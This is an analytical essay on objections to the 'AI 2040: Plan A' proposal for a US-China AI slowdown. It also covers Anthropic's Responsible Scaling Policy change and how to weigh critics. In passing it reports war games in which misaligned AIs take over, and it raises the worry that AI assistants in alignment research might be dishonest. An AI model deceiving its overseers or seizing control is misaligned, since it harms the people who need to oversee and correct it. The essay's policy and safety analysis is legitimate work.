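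Another objection, from a commenter, is that leaders don't always follow their countries' incentives. The commenter expects that American policy would change enormously if Xi Jinping insulted President Trump on television, even though the incentives would stay the same. If that's right, a deal that looks irrational could happen, and one that suits both countries could collapse over something trivial.

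A proposal that passes may still be bad. AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should ask for a blueprint, but having one isn't enough reason to hire the builder.

### How much an objection has to change

The authors give odds of 5–20% that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the published version of Rodriguez's interview with him. Lifland puts the chance of an AI takeover under Plan A at 28%, so either the two disagree or some takeovers don't count as total catastrophes.

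AI Futures Project acknowledges these poor odds in the announcement's subtitle, "The least bad plan we currently know of". An objection therefore has to do more than show that Plan A is dangerous. Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 22 percentage points higher under Plan A than under Plan B, and 47 points higher than under Plan D. An objection to how well Plan A would work has to lower its chance by more than 22 points to put another scored plan first, and by even more if it also lowers Plan B's chance. Critics may reject Lifland's figures, but the figures are a fair way to test whether an objection should change AI Futures Project's own view.

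### "Superintelligence is not near"

People who raise this objection mean different things by it. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. His objection is about what a superintelligence could do once it existed, so showing a graph of AI progress won't answer it.

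The technologist Ramez Naam objects to the speed of the takeoff. He thinks that returns in AI diminish too steeply for software improvements alone to produce an explosion. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs that might plausibly want to do harm. Mowshowitz doubts that Naam would accept any such evidence, and points out that the takeoff in the authors' scenarios doesn't depend on software alone.

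Kokotajlo's reply to 80,000 Hours is mostly about speed. As far as he can tell, the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing faster than exponentially, although METR's test has become too easy to show this clearly. He also estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth roughly $40 trillion a year, and that Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years if its recent growth continued. He doesn't expect that, but thinks even OpenAI's slower growth, about threefold a year, would bring very high revenues by the early 2030s.

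The revenue argument seems weak because fast-growing companies usually slow down, and a company can earn a great deal from an AI that can't do research alone. The stronger argument is that people who named a specific barrier to deep learning have nearly always seen it overcome within a couple of years. That's a good reason to distrust a confident sceptic, but it doesn't help you decide whether to expect superintelligence in 2030 or 2045.

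If the objection is true, it counts against Plans A, B, C+, C and S, and the best option is Plan D or some ordinary regulation. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks Plan A's supporters and detractors mainly disagree about this. He would side with the detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were confident that superintelligence is coming in 2030, but he isn't confident of either. He calls the plan naive but suspects that every other option is "naive squared".

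Someone as unsure as Buterin can choose a plan without settling whether superintelligence is coming. Suppose Plan A gains 47 points over Plan D if it is coming. If it isn't, Plan A restricts everyone needlessly, which you might consider as bad as adding 5 points to the risk of takeover. You would then prefer Plan A if the chance of superintelligence is above 5/(47 + 5), or about 10%. If you consider the needless restrictions as bad as 50 points, the threshold rises to just above 50%. (This leaves out any harm from the restrictions if superintelligence does come.) Naam calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", so his threshold is presumably high, and he and Kokotajlo could choose differently even if they agreed on every forecast.

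Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on triggers, events that would make everyone much more open to a slowdown. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and "something involving slaughterbots" (small killer drones). Sceptics could accept the deal because they don't expect the triggers to happen, and worriers because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make this agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

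The triggers may also come too late. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first. If he's right, AI could be improving itself before unemployment gets near 25%. In many of the roughly one hundred war games his team has run, the United States and China agree to a drastic shutdown, but usually after an AI has gone rogue. A useful list would need an earlier trigger, such as AI doing most of a leading company's research unaided. The verification equipment would also have to exist by then. According to the interview's summary, the first installations would cost single-digit billions of dollars, so building them now looks like a reasonable hedge for someone with Buterin's doubts.

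### "The US or China would never agree"

The most careful version of this objection is in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic who shares some of the plan's aims. The plan depends on China recognizing that it will fall behind. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many technologies in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots. A rising and confident country would have to decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid its downfall, and its leaders might not believe this even if it were true.

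In a reply under the essay, one of the plan's authors concedes that the argument for why China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since whoever is falling behind gains most from a slowdown. But that isn't enough, because both countries have to want the deal. The leader also has to fear something other than falling behind, such as losing control of its own AI.

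Kokotajlo says much the same in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, and he doesn't expect them to want a deal while both are true. Asked which country is less likely to want a deal, he tentatively picks the United States, because it's ahead.

Other critics object to the terms. One whom Mowshowitz discusses thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that locks in American superiority, and in Plan A the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. If American leaders insist on that lead and Chinese leaders refuse, there may be no terms that both would sign. Mowshowitz replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed. Kokotajlo's example is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which nobody was considering until Hitler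 invaded. These examples show that a deal can't be ruled out, but not that one is likely, and the authors' 5–20% estimate already allows for this objection.

The objection applies to Plans A and S, which need a deal, but hardly at all to the other plans, so it can help you choose between them. It shouldn't stop a president from offering a deal. Whether it should stop a foundation from promoting Plan A depends on how much easier the alternatives are to promote. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it to Plan C+ instead lowers the risk by 0.20 points. So the foundation should campaign for Plan C+ only if the same money would shift its odds more than 2.35 times as much as Plan A's. That could easily be true of domestic regulation.

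The foundation may not have to choose, because Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order. He now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He credits feedback from several people and agrees with part of a criticism by Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before its release. In Kokotajlo's version of that criticism, the plan relied too readily on Washington's assumption that America can't regulate AI until China does.

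One possible first step is to make companies use about 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. He expects it to slow China too, but says he hasn't thought this through in detail. With this step, the first year of a revised Plan A would look a lot like Plan C+ and could start without waiting for China.

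### "Monitored computing enables surveillance"

Under Plan A, inspectors would tap the optical cables in data centres and could read what the AI chips are processing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if the whole economy runs on AI, as Plan A's authors expect, governments could then read almost everything.

The plan allows some "zero data retention", meaning the operator doesn't store what customers write, but the critic reports that it caps fully private consumer use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none, so the fully private share could end up around one millionth of the total. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. It has elaborate ways to stop a country leaving the deal but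 nothing comparable to stop a government dropping the privacy rules, so the critic says it offers only a hope that those rules will last.

The author who replied argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about how anyone trains it. They thought only Plan S could plausibly be less scary.

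This is the right comparison, but the answer only partly works. If many companies in many countries have good AI, a customer can look for one that protects privacy. But publishing how companies train their models doesn't reveal whether an agency is reading your conversations. A commenter who mostly defended the plan noted that the American government could, in theory, already read what people write to models on large commercial servers. Another replied that the government would have to lie to the company about its reasons, whereas under Plan A it would already have access to the hardware.

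The main remaining objection is to the ban on open-weight models. The critic argues that private options protect even people who don't use them, much as widespread encryption stops governments from treating everyone who encrypts as a suspect. But the critic also said the chance that people will still be able to run leading models at home throughout an intelligence explosion was "pretty low". If governments would ban open weights anyway, the ban is a weak reason to prefer the default, although you can still oppose it.

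The author also suggested a fix, saying that Plan A would "still work OK" without the ban and with much more private computing. But the author agreed that open weights would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst.

Another commenter thought no patch could work, because whoever carries out a plan that protects the public would always prefer an otherwise identical plan that also gives them all the power. The commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A instead of Plan A without the privacy. The author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments watching each other are much better than one dictator. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the question about China. The commenter's argument applies to every plan except S, so it should make you more pessimistic about all of those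 plans, but it doesn't help you choose among A, B, C and D.

Whether the surveillance objection is decisive therefore depends on what you expect to happen. If you've ruled out a shutdown and expect superintelligence soon, it's a reason to patch Plan A. If you think a shutdown could last, it counts in favour of S. If you doubt that superintelligence is coming, you would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

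### "No procedure settles disputes between governments"

In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they can't test an AI's safety before release if it keeps changing afterwards. The president calls Xi, and after bargaining, threats and yelling, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

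In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic complains that an agreement is supposed to replace exactly this. The World Trade Organization has a procedure for disputes so that the more powerful country doesn't simply get its way. Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's chips, but barely mentions what they would do before that. The critic doubts that this is an oversight, because a procedure that suited either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

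The authors had debated how much structure to include. One of them replied to the critic, inviting him or her to propose something better and saying that transparency plus muddling through is still better than the status quo. The critic answered that the lack of structure is itself an obstacle to adoption. An official in Beijing or Washington would be putting the economy at the mercy of the country's greatest rival. That danger would be concrete, while the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, and the official would want to know how the two countries would settle disputes.

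The rejoinder is convincing. "Better than the status quo" is a good answer to doubts about whether the plan would work, but an official's refusal to sign without a procedure is a reason to think it won't happen. Kokotajlo pictures something looser than a treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, as in the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union. But those allies were already fighting a common enemy, and neither had given the other the power to shut down its economy.

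An obvious fix is to let either country pause disputed research for, say, six months while both examine it. Neither would then have to trust a third country to break ties. But a government could abuse this power by holding up a rival's best work for commercial reasons, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't want a world in which companies can only do what Washington or Beijing approves of. The time limit would reduce that problem but not remove it.

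The objection doesn't apply to Plans B, C or D, which involve no agreement. Plan S does, but a simple ban leaves fewer technical judgements to dispute. So the objection slightly favours S over A, and it is a strong reason to write the missing half of the deal.

### "The signal for destroying compute is ambiguous"

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can detect a missile launch by radar and knows that the other can too. The critic argues that a government deciding whether a rival's AI research justified destroying its chips would have no such clear signal. Its position would be like having to rely on a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, who concluded that a missile might have been launched.

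China might also use the switch if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, since it could then gain by destroying everyone's chips.

Governments would see much more of their rivals' work under Plan A than under the MAIM proposal, because companies would publish their research as they did it. Even with the same facts, governments might still disagree about how dangerous that work was.

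Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that his "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Rodriguez raised a related worry from Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised this part of the plan. Once the economy depends on AI, a government might let a rival break the deal because destroying the chips would cost too much. Kokotajlo described a scenario in which American companies announce that they can build superintelligence safely, other countries are doubtful but not terrified, and everyone "hopes and prays" that it will be fine.

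He still prefers this to the default, since people would have had several more years to study the problem. He also says that anybody building superintelligence runs the risk that officials will make a mistake, and that people who can't accept that risk should choose Plan S. That's fair when comparing Plan A with Plans B, C and D, where officials would know less. But the chips built during the deal add a separate danger. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed them, the race would resume with far more computing power than before and could be over in a month instead of a year.

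Invented numbers can give a rough sense of how much this matters. Suppose Plan A has an 85% chance of avoiding a takeover if the deal holds, and 15% if it collapses with the new chips intact. If 19% of deals collapse that way, the overall chance is about 72%, which is Lifland's figure. Half of deals would have to collapse that way to bring Plan A down to Plan B's 50%.

Plan A can also be compared with Davidson's version of it, which would let companies improve their software but stop them from building up so much computing power. A collapse of the deal would then be less dangerous, because new data centres take a long time to build. Suppose his version succeeds 80% of the time if the deal holds and 25% if it collapses. It beats the original if more than a third of deals collapse. The objection can therefore be decisive between two versions of Plan A even when it isn't decisive between A and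 B.

Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version "a very reasonable alternative plan". He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, because new kinds of AI seem riskier to him than larger numbers of the same kind, and because a safe design might need ten times as much computing power. Someone from Lightcone, whose staff worked on *AI 2040* for months, favours a similar version called Plan A* in the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement. The commenter thinks that restricting chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The people closest to the plan take this objection seriously and disagree about it, and the answer depends mainly on how likely you think a collapse is.

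### "Growth is overestimated"

In *AI 2040*, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33 and then approaches one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Ngo expects much slower growth, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A reader of that article who installs AI systems for a living gives the clearest explanation of why. The reader mostly accepts the scenario's dates for AI capability, but sees a "muck layer" of legal liability, purchasing rules, unwritten knowledge and organisations that resist change between what an AI can do and what it changes. So far, better models have needed more people to deploy them. If new companies have to displace the old ones instead, that has historically taken decades.

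Kokotajlo partly concedes the point about society, which he expects to change more slowly than you would guess from the raw numbers, because people will still think at their usual speed. Mowshowitz also thinks "AI 2040: Plan A" is too optimistic about growth, but agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that this hardly affects its recommendations.

That's mostly right. Governments would still want to avoid an intelligence explosion if the economy grew at only 10% a year. Slower growth would even help by making the threat to destroy the chips more believable, because less of the economy would depend on AI.

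If the growth objection is right, the case for Plan A over Plan S, the shutdown, is weaker. *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that its plan would last longer than a shutdown, partly because a citizens' dividend from the booming economy would give people a reason to put up with it. With a small dividend, both plans would require the public to give something up for little in return. The objection is decisive only for someone who already thought the two plans were nearly equal.

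### "Too many unlikely things must go right"

When Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, first read the plan, he concluded that it was unrealistic. He then noticed that he could instead have concluded that the problem was really hard and this was the best plan so far. Mowshowitz adds that every detailed story contains unlikely events, even an accurate account of what actually happens.

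In its simple form, this objection applies to any plan. One could also object that Plan D requires companies to solve alignment at full speed, keep rivals from stealing their models, and avoid a war over them. Lifland's 72% and the authors' 5–20% are already supposed to account for such unlikely requirements. A critic who thinks the authors forgot some of them needs to say which.

Richard Ngo's objection, "selective optimism," is more specific. In Mowshowitz's summary, Ngo calls Plan A an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell which parts to aim for and which the authors included for realism. The authors had foreseen this problem when they described their method. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives an example. In the story, a group of countries called the Consortium makes a series of wise decisions, and readers can't tell whether the authors predict this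 or only hope for it. If they only hope for it, their case is weaker than it looks.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he feels a bit bad about the confusion over which parts of Plan A are predictions and which are recommendations. He counts everything as a prediction except the main recommendations, which a supplement lists. By that rule, the wise Consortium is a prediction about what governments would do if they had slowed down and could see each other's research, so it needs evidence.

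The war games provide a little evidence. In about ten of them, players started from an informal agreement to do something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average than the others. But in roughly two games, the players limited computing power without making research public. Alignment research made little progress for several years, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and split the world with Xi. Ten games is a very small sample, and the authors ran them, but they suggest that the plan depends on public research, which the story alone couldn't show.

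Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, defends the plan as fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, but his reason is that its core, verification and very strong transparency, would go pretty far alone. Some authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo disagreed, because auditors who visit once a month can miss things or be fooled. If he's right, the objection that the plan needs "too many unlikely things" can be replaced by a much better one, that it needs one particular unlikely thing. It would be useful to know how much of Plan A's 22-point lead over Plan B would remain if monthly audits replaced total research transparency.

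### "Alignment is too hard, so stop entirely"

Nate Soares of MIRI calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts the plan would work. He thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. In his view, the honest answer would be to back off from anything like current methods, and people would be unlikely to listen.

The objection that AIs can't be trusted to help with alignment attacks a premise Plan A needs. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if only humans did the research, even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He is counting on perhaps a billion human-level AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people and honestly trying to help. If they aren't honest, or if they're honest but mistaken in ways nobody can detect, the extra years don't help much. Only Plan S avoids this objection. It applies more strongly to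 Plans B, C and D, which also rely on AI to help with alignment but allow less time.

To choose S, though, you also have to believe that a shutdown could last. Suppose a lasting shutdown avoids a takeover 90% of the time, while one that collapses does no better than Plan D, which avoids it 25% of the time. If Plan A avoids it 72% of the time, S is better only if the shutdown has at least a 72% chance of lasting. Now suppose alignment is as hard as Soares thinks, so that Plan A succeeds 30% of the time and a renewed race 5%. S is then better if the shutdown has just a 29% chance of lasting. (The 72% for Plan A and 25% for Plan D are Lifland's, and the other inputs are invented.) Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades, so his choice depends on how long a shutdown would last, while Soares's seems to depend on how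 hard alignment is.

What people would do with the extra time matters too. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to use the time to make humans more intelligent. The author who replied thought this almost impossible for most people in less than 30 years. The authors expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade, so the two sides also disagree about how durable a shutdown would be.

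Another reader wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other, as well as limiting chips, in case someone discovers an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. This is nearly the opposite of Plan A's transparency. The author replied that the restriction would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and was open to it if the political will appeared. Someone else asked what would keep the deal stable once both governments knew such an algorithm and could run it in secret. The reader who proposed the restriction had no real answer, and even then expected extinction within three years with 95% probability. This reader saw secrecy only as a way to gain time in the hope of some miracle.

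Soares thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to S, and that it "doesn't look completely fatal", so he doesn't conclude that governments should refuse it. This suggests amending the plan to specify in advance what evidence would turn the slowdown into a shutdown. Plan A already allows the pause at expert level to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But Soares worries that people will wrongly think they have solved it, so the plan would need a test that a popular but wrong solution would fail, and nobody in this exchange says what that test would be.

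### The eight verdicts

The last column marks the verdicts that could reverse for a reader with different premises.

| Objection | Plans it counts against | Would it change the choice? | Patch | Depends on the reader's premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is not near | All except D | Yes, to D or ordinary regulation | Agree on early triggers and build verification equipment now | Yes: forecasts, and how bad needless restrictions would be |
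| The US or China would never agree | A and S | Not for a president; possibly to C+ for a funder | Regulate at home first, then invite China | Yes: who is choosing, and which plan is easier to promote |
| Monitored computing enables surveillance | All except S, though the cable taps belong to A | Possibly, to S or D | Allow open-weight models and more private computing | Yes: the value of privacy, and how private the default would be |
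| No procedure settles disputes | A, and S a little | Probably not, but it should change Plan A | Temporary holds on disputed research | Only slightly |
| The signal for destroying compute is ambiguous | A; official error threatens all except S | Possibly, to a version of A with fewer chips | Limit new data centres | Yes: how likely the deal is to collapse |
| Growth is overestimated | Mainly A | No, unless A and S were nearly equal | None needed | Only slightly |
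| Too many unlikely things must go right | All | No, unless ordinary auditing is all that governments will accept and it isn't enough | Find out how well the plan works with ordinary auditing | Partly: how essential public research is |
| Alignment is too hard, so stop entirely | All except S | Yes, to S, if a shutdown could last | Decide in advance what would turn the slowdown into a shutdown | Yes: how hard alignment is, and how long a shutdown would hold |

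## When is it a mistake to dismiss an objection as cheap?

You can call almost any objection cheap. You can say that a short one took no effort, that a long one was probably written by a language model, that a common one is a stock complaint, or that one raised by a single person is nitpicking. Each of these replies takes even less work than the objection did, and you can make it without finding a mistake in the objection.

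The people who wrote a plan usually sort the objections to it, because they receive them and know the plan best. They also have a reason to call an objection cheap, since then they don't have to answer it. They can do this without being dishonest. Someone who has read "China would cheat" two hundred times may see the same complaint in the next message, even if it describes a new way to cheat.

Suppose one objection in ten is sound. If the authors would call 90% of the sound ones cheap, and 95% of the unsound ones, their verdict lowers the chance that an objection is sound from 10% to 9.5%. If a more careful reader would say it of only 20% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones, the chance drops to about 2%. (All these rates are invented.)

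Authors can also bias how objections to their plan are sorted by choosing the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* mentions the argument that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off criticism of their whole approach. A rule that objections must be specific makes this easier, because authors can correct a budget figure and appear open-minded while ignoring everyone who thinks the approach is wrong. Nate Soares's doubt about Plan A, that people working with AIs on alignment would converge on wrong answers, is much less specific than a budget correction, but it could change which plan you should choose.

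### What do critics owe?

Some people sort objections by who made them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared one frequent commenter on the site to a coach who doesn't play the sport and complains at length whenever anyone moves. In *Killing Socrates*, Duncan Sabien makes a related complaint about critics who don't build anything.

Davis (2025), in *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant*, finds this attitude puzzling. He had published a post that mistakenly treated a certain collection of functions as having a finite size, although some of them grow without limit. A commenter pointed out the mistake, and the correction was valuable because it was right. It would have been just as right if the commenter had never written a post, had no degree, or had been a program that produced the correction by printing random characters.

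Davis concedes that a critic's record can matter before you know whether the criticism is right. You wouldn't let a program that prints random text comment on your blog, because almost all of its comments would be gibberish. But he doesn't think writing posts is good evidence that someone writes good comments, since both are just writing.

Habryka replied that criticism is often easy to produce, often wrong and hard to evaluate. Except in technical fields such as computer security, where critics can quickly prove their point, he thinks a critic is in effect asking the author for a long exchange. The author needs some reason to expect that exchange to be worthwhile, such as good original work by the critic.

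Another commenter answered that most critics aren't asking for an exchange and would be happy with "oops, good pickup". The commenter also asked why you couldn't judge critics by their other criticisms, which seems like the better test. As someone else in the discussion noted, many good editors are failed novelists, so an editor's novels are a poor guide to their editing.

Davis is mostly asking whether an objection is true, while Habryka is mostly asking whether to spend time finding out. Suppose 2% of a stranger's objections are sound, 20% of objections from a critic with a good record are sound, and a sound objection is worth 50 hours of your work. It is then worth spending up to one hour checking the stranger's objection and up to ten hours checking the other critic's. If the check takes ten minutes, both objections are worth checking, so the difference in the critics' records doesn't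 matter. If it takes five hours, only the objection from the critic with the good record is worth checking.

Once you've checked an objection thoroughly, the critic's record no longer matters. If you decide not to check it, you haven't learnt anything about whether it's true. The stranger's objection still has a 2% chance of being sound, so you should file it as "not examined". A common mistake is to file it as "answered", because then nobody will look at it again.

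### Should critics have to write their own scenario?

Daniel Kokotajlo has asked critics for more than a good record. In a discussion of Vitalik Buterin's response to *AI 2027*, he challenged people to write their own scenarios. A commenter on Davis's post objected that this makes critics predict far more than their criticism requires. For example, titotal didn't need to describe the next ten years to show that several different curves fit METR's data.

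One commenter defended Kokotajlo by arguing that most people discuss the future of AI in vague terms, and that whoever has done the most to change this has the best right to ask others for a little help. The commenter compared him to someone who redecorates a neglected common room and then hears complaints from people who didn't help. Another commenter replied that people can point out a problem without doing the work themselves, just as someone allergic to the room's new plants can say so without redecorating it.

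They also disagreed about whether the request would produce more scenarios or make useful critics leave. The defender had seen no evidence that it reduced criticism, and nobody offered evidence that it increased the number of scenarios.

Whether it is fair to ask critics for an alternative plan depends on what they are claiming. A critic who has found a bug in a model only needs to describe it. One who says a different plan would work better should say what would happen under that plan, but a page might be enough. *AI 2040* is 90 pages long and took a team months, so requiring every critic to produce something comparable would silence nearly everyone.

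### "Companies won't keep a promise to pause"

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause scaling or delay deployment if it couldn't put them in place. An obvious objection is that companies stop keeping voluntary promises when the promises become expensive. This objection can be stated in one sentence and applies to every promise of this kind.

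In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

At least one critic had made a much more detailed argument than the one-sentence version. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, an essay from 2023, attacked what it called the "white knight clause", which lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system because it fears that worse companies will get there first. The critic pointed out that no company thinks of itself as the bad one, so all of them could use the excuse, and concluded that the clause was "effectively killing commitments". Anthropic's own version was weaker than the one the critic was most worried about. The critic also complained that the danger thresholds were badly defined, and didn't expect companies to carry out ambitious policies without government intervention.

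Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, and they match these complaints closely.

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before they finished.
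- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Semafor also reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This remark is very close to the white knight clause.

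The critic's solution is less convincing than the criticism. The essay proposed replacing vague thresholds with probabilities, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. But if Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model was good enough at biology to be dangerous, it would probably have had even more trouble estimating the chance that the model would kill 80 million people.

Even a supporter of responsible scaling policies could see the problem. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who was helping to develop and promote them, warned that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

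*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a critic said Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, or for how long. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that the critic clearly hadn't read the policy, and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". Hubinger had a point, since Anthropic had stated its commitment to pause in large bold type. But in 2026 Anthropic itself described the policy's thresholds as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", so anyone who took Hubinger's word had dismissed an objection that turned out to be largely right.

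People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change but wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it couldn't back out of its commitments. Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

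The substitution test could have misled people here. The objection applies just as well to another company's voluntary policy, so it looks generic. But it doesn't apply to a law, because a company can't repeal a law when a rival catches up. The objection was therefore useless for choosing between two companies' policies, though potentially decisive for a legislator wondering whether voluntary policies made legislation unnecessary.

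The objection was a much weaker reason for Anthropic to have no policy at all. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's assessment of its own work, but a promise can do some good before a company abandons it.

### "Governments will never act together"

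This objection turned out differently. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but was noncommittal about "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology.

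InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no start date for the planned US-China AI incident channel, and that nobody had specified which incidents would count or what each country would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

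None of the announced terms limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre. The experts who spoke to VOA didn't expect the talks to cover comprehensive governance of AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel.

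If the objection is that governments will never do anything together about AI, it's false, but hardly any plan depends on that. Plan A depends on whether governments would accept limits and inspections, and a dialogue is only weak evidence that they would. Suppose you gave such a deal a 10% chance, and thought a dialogue like this one was 60% likely if there would eventually be a deal and 40% likely if there wouldn't. Seeing the dialogue should then raise your estimate to about 14%.

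The dialogue may matter more for smaller proposals. If Triolo is right, the channel now needs a domestic duty to report AI incidents in order to work, which gives legislators another reason to support that duty. Someone who had dismissed all international cooperation as hopeless would have missed that reason.

### Two cases don't give a success rate

The wording of these two stock objections made it likely that the one about companies would turn out right and the one about governments wrong, so the results are a poor basis for judging other stock objections to companies or governments. "Companies won't keep the promise" has no deadline, so a broken promise confirms it, but a company that has kept its promise for two years hasn't refuted it. "Governments will never act together" has no deadline either, so events can hardly ever confirm it, but a single joint action refutes it.

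Choosing cases after the fact can also mislead. Suppose critics make 1,000 stock objections and ten turn out to be decisive. Someone who looks for dismissed objections that proved right will find ten persuasive examples. A reader who sees only those examples may conclude that authors should stop dismissing objections, and will then spend 99% of their time on ones that don't matter.

It can also be hard to check critics' claims to have been right. After Anthropic changed its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay searched for an earlier statement of this view by Yudkowsky and found none. Another remembered him making such predictions in front of more than 30 people at an event in 2024. That's good evidence for those who were there, but everyone else has to rely on attendees' memories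 of exactly what he said and how confidently. The first commenter contrasted Yudkowsky's case with a post by Mikhail Samin from November 2025, three months before the change, that called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

Habryka did better than most people by turning his disagreement with Hubinger into a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The question was whether Anthropic's October 2023 security commitments would cause it to pause scaling for at least one month, and he and Hubinger would decide the answer together. The market's estimate was 21% at one point and 11% at another, and Mowshowitz reported it at about 0% after the policy changed. You can't learn much about stock objections in general from one market, but a few hundred similar questions, written before anyone knew the answers, would give you a success rate.

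### Critics who mean it

An author who worries about dismissing too many objections could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled experiments on this in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) and found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique than when they received only an expert's advice.

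Schwenk also looked at dialectical inquiry, in which the critic presents a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. The evidence that this works better than plain expert advice was less clear. So these experiments don't support the idea that criticism is useful only when it comes with an alternative, although most used business problems much simpler than an AI treaty.

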